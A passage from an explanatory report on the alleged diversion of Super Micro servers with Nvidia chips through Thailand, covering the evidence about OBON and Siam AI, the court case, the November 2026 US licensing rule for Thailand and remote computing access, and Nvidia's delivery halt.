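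The strongest document linking the two companies is OBON's May 2024 press release, which directs readers to Siam AI's website. It shows that OBON started the project and that the companies presented themselves to the public together. But the release concerns a data centre in Bangkok and doesn't mention sales to China. It also cannot show what the relationship was a year later, when the largest alleged diversion took place. Ratanaphon said he had left OBON and so could not comment on the suspicions about it.

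He spoke as OBON's chief executive in May 2024, in the middle of the quarter in which Company-1 spent nearly $100 million with Super Micro. If OBON was Company-1, he was running it during at least part of the period the indictment covers. The U.S. Attorney's Office refers to "certain executives" of Company-1 without naming them, and neither prosecutors nor Bloomberg's sources have publicly said he was one of them. The orders may have looked ordinary at the time, since OBON had just announced an Nvidia project costing over $300 million. His departure date, which would help show how much of the alleged scheme he could have known about, is not public.

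The evidence that Siam AI and OBON shared an office is thin. When Bloomberg's reporter visited OBON's official address, a building employee confirmed that OBON staff worked there. The lobby directory in the seven-storey building listed Siam AI but not OBON. Siam AI replied that it "maintains independent headquarters and does not share an office with OBON". Both accounts can be true, because two companies can rent separate floors of one building. A shared address would fit their common origin, but it would not show that they traded with each other or that either knew what the other was shipping.

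The only evidence about the servers themselves is one anonymous person's statement to Bloomberg that OBON was among Siam AI's suppliers. The statement included no dates or quantities. If it is true, some of OBON's servers went to a Thai company that had a use for them, and the two companies had dealings after they separated. Buying from OBON would not make Siam AI a party to OBON's other sales. In its statement after the article appeared, Siam AI addressed the matter of the office but did not otherwise clarify its relationship with OBON.

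Ratanaphon said Siam AI imports GPUs for its own use, which amounts to denying that it passes them on. The known size of its business is consistent with that. There is some evidence that it received roughly 1,200 GPUs, about 2% of what $2.5 billion would have bought. Even if OBON had supplied all of them, nearly all of Company-1's purchases would have gone elsewhere. Siam AI could still have bought more GPUs than it has announced and sold some, but no public evidence suggests that it did.

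Siam AI's written promise to obey US export laws adds little. A Super Micro spokesperson used almost exactly the same sentence in the same article, so it is probably standard compliance language. The promise also leaves out what the company bought, from whom, and where the machines are. Serial numbers would be much better evidence. Investigators could compare those of the servers at Siam AI's sites with Super Micro's records of what it sold to Company-1. Because of the replica servers, they would also have to check that the machines work.

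Siam AI does not seem to have featured in the main reporting on diversion during 2025. The articles Warren cited from that year included two investigations of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought very large amounts of Nvidia hardware, and a Financial Times report on $1 billion of smuggled chips. None had Siam AI in its headline. Bloomberg's account of Siam AI's history mentioned no earlier accusation. In September 2026 C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit trade, published a study of how restricted chips reach China. Its summary also singled out Megaspeed, and the diverted shipments it described went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. This is only modest evidence in Siam AI's favour, because C4ADS found $13.4 million of such shipments and said its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

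### Who was supposed to notice

Nvidia sells many of its chips to manufacturers such as Super Micro, which sell finished servers to customers. The audits in the indictment were therefore Super Micro's, and Company-1 did not have to be an Nvidia partner to obtain Nvidia chips. Siam AI's partner status does not show how carefully anyone checked OBON.

Under US rules, sellers are expected to ask questions. Warren's letter quoted BIS guidance on "red flags", which are unusual circumstances suggesting that a product may be going to a forbidden user or place. A seller that goes ahead without an explanation risks being treated as if it knew the product was going there. If OBON was Company-1, a trading firm with registered capital of about $3 million bought $2.5 billion of servers, which was an obvious red flag. Someone else almost certainly provided most of the money.

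Super Micro's own investigators reported in August 2026 that they had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, noted that the company gave few details. It had dismissed some employees for breaking its policies or code of conduct. It also said it had found no sales of controlled products to banned companies, but this is weak evidence against the alleged scheme, which worked by selling to a company that was not banned. In 2024, when the scheme was already under way according to the indictment, an internal review of 11 export transactions had found no sign of diversion.

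Nvidia told Bloomberg that its partners "must be committed to strict compliance at every level", and that its checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. It was referring to a separate scheme to smuggle chips through Thailand, which US authorities said in March 2026 they had thwarted. The quoted remarks did not mention OBON or Siam AI, and Bloomberg reported no change in Siam AI's partner status. The article also mentioned another partner's Chinese parent company, which had disclosed to Beijing that it had acquired Super Micro servers containing banned Nvidia chips.

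Warren asked whether Nvidia's audit committee had reviewed the company's customer checks since the indictment, and whether outside auditors had examined them. She also asked for the basis for statements by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

Huang has since abandoned that position. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to CNA's *Nvidia CEO acknowledges chip smuggling in public grilling at US Senate* (2026). Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) shows that senators pressed him on Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed.

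### The case in December 2026

One defendant, Sun, changed his plea from not guilty to guilty on 8 October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors. He admitted four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the three charges announced in March. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that the court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Whether he agreed to cooperate is not public.

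His plea makes it much harder to argue that the smuggling never happened. It does not establish Liaw's guilt, and reports of the plea did not identify Company-1.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed documents from Super Micro in a criminal investigation, and argued that they could help the defence. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has separately demanded Super Micro's records on customers, including the one in the indictment. In July authorities in Taiwan detained four Super Micro employees for questioning about sales to a technology company.

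Reports differ on Chang's legal status. Prosecutors called him a fugitive in March, and Bloomberg reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty. But *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Chang had not appeared in court. Defendants normally enter a plea in court, so Bloomberg's report may be mistaken.

The only known US measure that may directly affect OBON is the BIS request to hold shipments, and it applies only if OBON is Company-1. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule adding seven companies to its Entity List, which names businesses that cannot receive US-controlled goods without a licence. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists all seven, including Megaspeed's Thai company but not OBON or Siam AI. The omission does not clear either company, because the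 rule targeted a different network, made up of Megaspeed and six companies that *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as its affiliates.

A government spokesperson in Bangkok declined to comment to Bloomberg on the allegations. Evidence about Company-1 could next become public at Liaw's trial, where prosecutors will probably have to explain who ordered the servers and where they went.

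## US export rules for Thailand and the delivery halt of November 2026

The scheme alleged in the Super Micro case depended on servers bound for Thailand not needing a US licence. The US government twice planned to change this before it did so in November 2026.

### Two plans that came to nothing

The first plan came in the last days of the Biden administration, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025. The framework would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips, with countries sorted into tiers. It also created a control on the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of some closed AI models. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg told clients that exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

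Industry and US allies protested against the framework, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the later rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. The announcement left exporters unsure which parts still applied.

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a second, narrower plan, a rule restricting AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, because it suspected smugglers of using both countries to get chips into China. The department did not issue the rule, and Thai companies went on buying chips without a licence for another 16 months.

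### What a sale to a Thai company now requires

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Brazil, which BIS describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It also formally repeals the 2025 framework. Because it is an interim final rule, it applies during the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

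BIS said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said that no earlier BIS rule had come from outside the bureau.

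For a sale of Nvidia servers to a Thai cloud company, the steps are roughly these:

1. The seller checks whether the goods are on the control list. The main entries are 3A090, for chips above a set level of performance, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Every Nvidia model that Siam AI has bought or ordered, from the H100 to the GB200, is well above that level. Ordinary office servers are not.
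2. The seller checks where the buyer has its headquarters. If the buyer or its ultimate parent company is American, the sale needs no licence under the five-country requirement, provided that someone files the required reports, which Stan says are monthly.
3. For any other buyer, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the goods applies to BIS. That would usually be the server maker or a distributor, with the Thai company supplying details of its site, owners and customers.
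4. The seller also checks whether the data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. If so, a separate licence requirement applies, wherever the data centre is.

BIS judges applications under the data-centre requirement case by case. Thailand's Commerce Ministry said the same of licences for Thailand and stressed that the measure was not a ban, according to Bangkokbiznews (2026). Case-by-case review gives buyers little idea of their chances before they commit money. Goods already in transit when the rule took effect may qualify for a 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

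### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The data-centre requirement is the bigger change in principle. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore legally use one remotely in Bangkok.

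The new requirement applies only when a data centre provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, not counting the zero-skipping that doubles its advertised speed, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Each GPU in a GB200 rack scores about 40,000, so just over four racks reach the limit.

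Siam AI's 1,024 H100s come to about 16 million units, and its two delivered GB200 racks add nearly 6 million. It could therefore rent out roughly half of its known computing power to Chinese customers before this requirement applied. A company cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres networked to work as a unit. Morrison Foerster expects the method of adding up computing power to be a main subject of industry comments.

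The requirement also covers machines already installed. If a data centre starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies after delivery, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already renting above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a security threat.

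According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. A cloud company that relied on BIS's old advice may have to defend past business that it thought was allowed.

### The security case and the objections

BIS argues that computing power matters more than where the chip is. A developer that trains a model on rented chips gets the same model as one that owns them, and BIS says such models could help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The agency calls the limit on renting "a logical extension" of the ban on shipping chips to Chinese companies. This is a strong argument against unlimited renting, which made the ban easy to get around.

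Smuggling chips to China was already illegal, so the licence requirement for Thailand needs a different justification. Its main advantage is that the government can examine a buyer before delivery. In the Super Micro case, the seller's own staff were supposed to do this, and BIS asked for a hold only after most of the alleged diversions. A licensing officer might well have questioned the size of Company-1's orders. But licensing also relies on what applicants say, and people willing to forge leases and build replica servers might try to deceive a licensing officer too.

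Thai officials were mostly calm in public. The Commerce Ministry noted that only 0.7% of Thailand's chip imports came from the United States, and sought talks with Washington about the criteria and exemptions. That percentage is a poor measure of Thailand's exposure, because most advanced AI servers reach the country from factories in Asia and US rules apply to the technology wherever it ships from. Super Micro's servers for Company-1, for example, passed through Taiwan.

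Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (Coglianese, 2026) reported that the central bank expected limited impact if Thai businesses could meet the US requirements, but had not finished its assessment. The Board of Investment was more confident, saying in Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026) that the rule would not affect Thailand because the country's main digital investors were American. This is a fair argument about total investment, since those companies can use the exemption, but it does not apply to Siam AI, whose project the board approved in 2025.

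The Thailand Development Research Institute, a think tank, saw more danger, warning of effects on 750 billion baht (about $22 billion) of data-centre projects, according to a Bangkokbiznews report of December 2026. It sorted the projects by how much they relied on the technology and how close they were to Chinese companies. The China-linked share of Southeast Asia's data-centre capacity is uncertain; Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) put it at anywhere from 32 to 63%.

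An unnamed Thai industry source raised practical objections in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). The source said data centres would need specialist staff and new systems to find out who owns each customer, who ultimately uses the computing power, and whether the customer passes it on to someone else. Turning customers away could also leave chips idle. The article added that, according to analysts, some corporate customers might move to Amazon, Microsoft or Google for more certain access to new hardware.

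BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of US export rules. If Thailand is judged to be one of them, the possible consequences BIS lists include import restrictions and a lower status under those rules.

### Nvidia stops deliveries

Nvidia then went further than the rule required. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers containing its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro told buyers that Nvidia would not allow their orders to be shipped. The new rule covers the same four countries and Brazil.

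The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. It is also unclear whether the halt was still in force in early December. Even if Nvidia has lifted it, a Thai company still needs the licence.

Nvidia's reasons can only be inferred. A seller can be liable if it knows, or should know, that its servers are going to a forbidden use, and within days of the rule, routine orders needed new checks and paperwork. Nvidia may have stopped all deliveries as a precaution while lawyers sorted the orders. If so, deliveries would probably resume buyer by buyer, with American companies among the first.

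### What changes for a company like Siam AI

No public report describes an effect of the rule or the halt on Siam AI. The consequences below are inferred from the rule and what is known about the company.

Siam AI's installed chips can keep serving Thai customers. They may become more valuable, because rivals will find it harder to add capacity and rental prices could rise. But the rule covers transfers within Thailand as well as exports, so Siam AI would generally need a licence to sell a server to another Thai company. This makes the chips weaker security for loans such as GAIB's, because if a borrower defaulted, its chips would now be easiest to sell to an American buyer.

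Undelivered orders are most at risk from the export rules and the delivery halt. If any of the 46 GB200 racks missing from the public record were still on order, their seller would need a licence, and Nvidia's instruction would have stopped delivery regardless. The plan to move to the B300 faces the same obstacles. A buyer that has paid a deposit or borrowed money for such an order bears that cost while it waits.

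Repairs are a smaller problem that grows with time. Fans, cables and power supplies are ordinary goods, but a replacement GPU is itself a controlled chip, so its supplier would need a licence unless a repair exception applies. Without replacements, a cloud company can take parts from one server to keep others running, but its capacity gradually shrinks.

Siam AI will need a licence by February if its unnamed large customers include Chinese companies that together use more than the limit. Nothing public suggests this, and a customer base of Thai universities, hospitals and agencies would make the checks fairly easy.

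The exemption hurts Siam AI's sales pitch most. Thai ownership set the company apart from other Nvidia partners, but because of that ownership suppliers now need a licence to sell to it, while an American competitor in the same building can buy without one. The disadvantage is mainly against large US companies, since Vietnamese-owned GreenNode and Japan's DataSection have no American parent either.

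### Thailand's other sources of AI computing

The state has its own supercomputer, LANTA, run by the National Science and Technology Development Agency, Siam AI's partner on the Thai language model. It opened in 2022 with 704 Nvidia A100 chips, from the generation before the H100. By the US measure, it has about a fifth of the computing power of Siam AI's H100 cluster. That is useful for research and adapting existing models, but too little for a national AI cloud. Expanding LANTA with new Nvidia chips would also require a licence, because the exemption covers American companies but not friendly governments.

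The large domestic partnerships, Gulf Edge's with Google Cloud and Advanced Info Service's with Oracle, may have better access to hardware. Whether their machines are exempt probably depends on who receives and uses them. If Google or Oracle does, the exemption should apply, but if the Thai partner buys and runs the servers, a licence may be necessary. Giving the American company the most control therefore makes the supply safest, but it also leaves the data more exposed to American court orders.

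The industry source in The Nation Thailand expected Chinese cloud providers in the country to turn to Chinese-developed technology if they could not expand with US chips. A Thai agency could rent that technology too, but it would then depend on the Chinese government instead of the US government.

Siam AI has no publicly known role in the government's response to the rule. Its documented ties to the state are still the investment privileges and the language-model memorandum, both from 2025. In November 2026 the Board of Investment reassured the public by pointing to American investors, which suggests officials expect them to supply most of Thailand's AI capacity.
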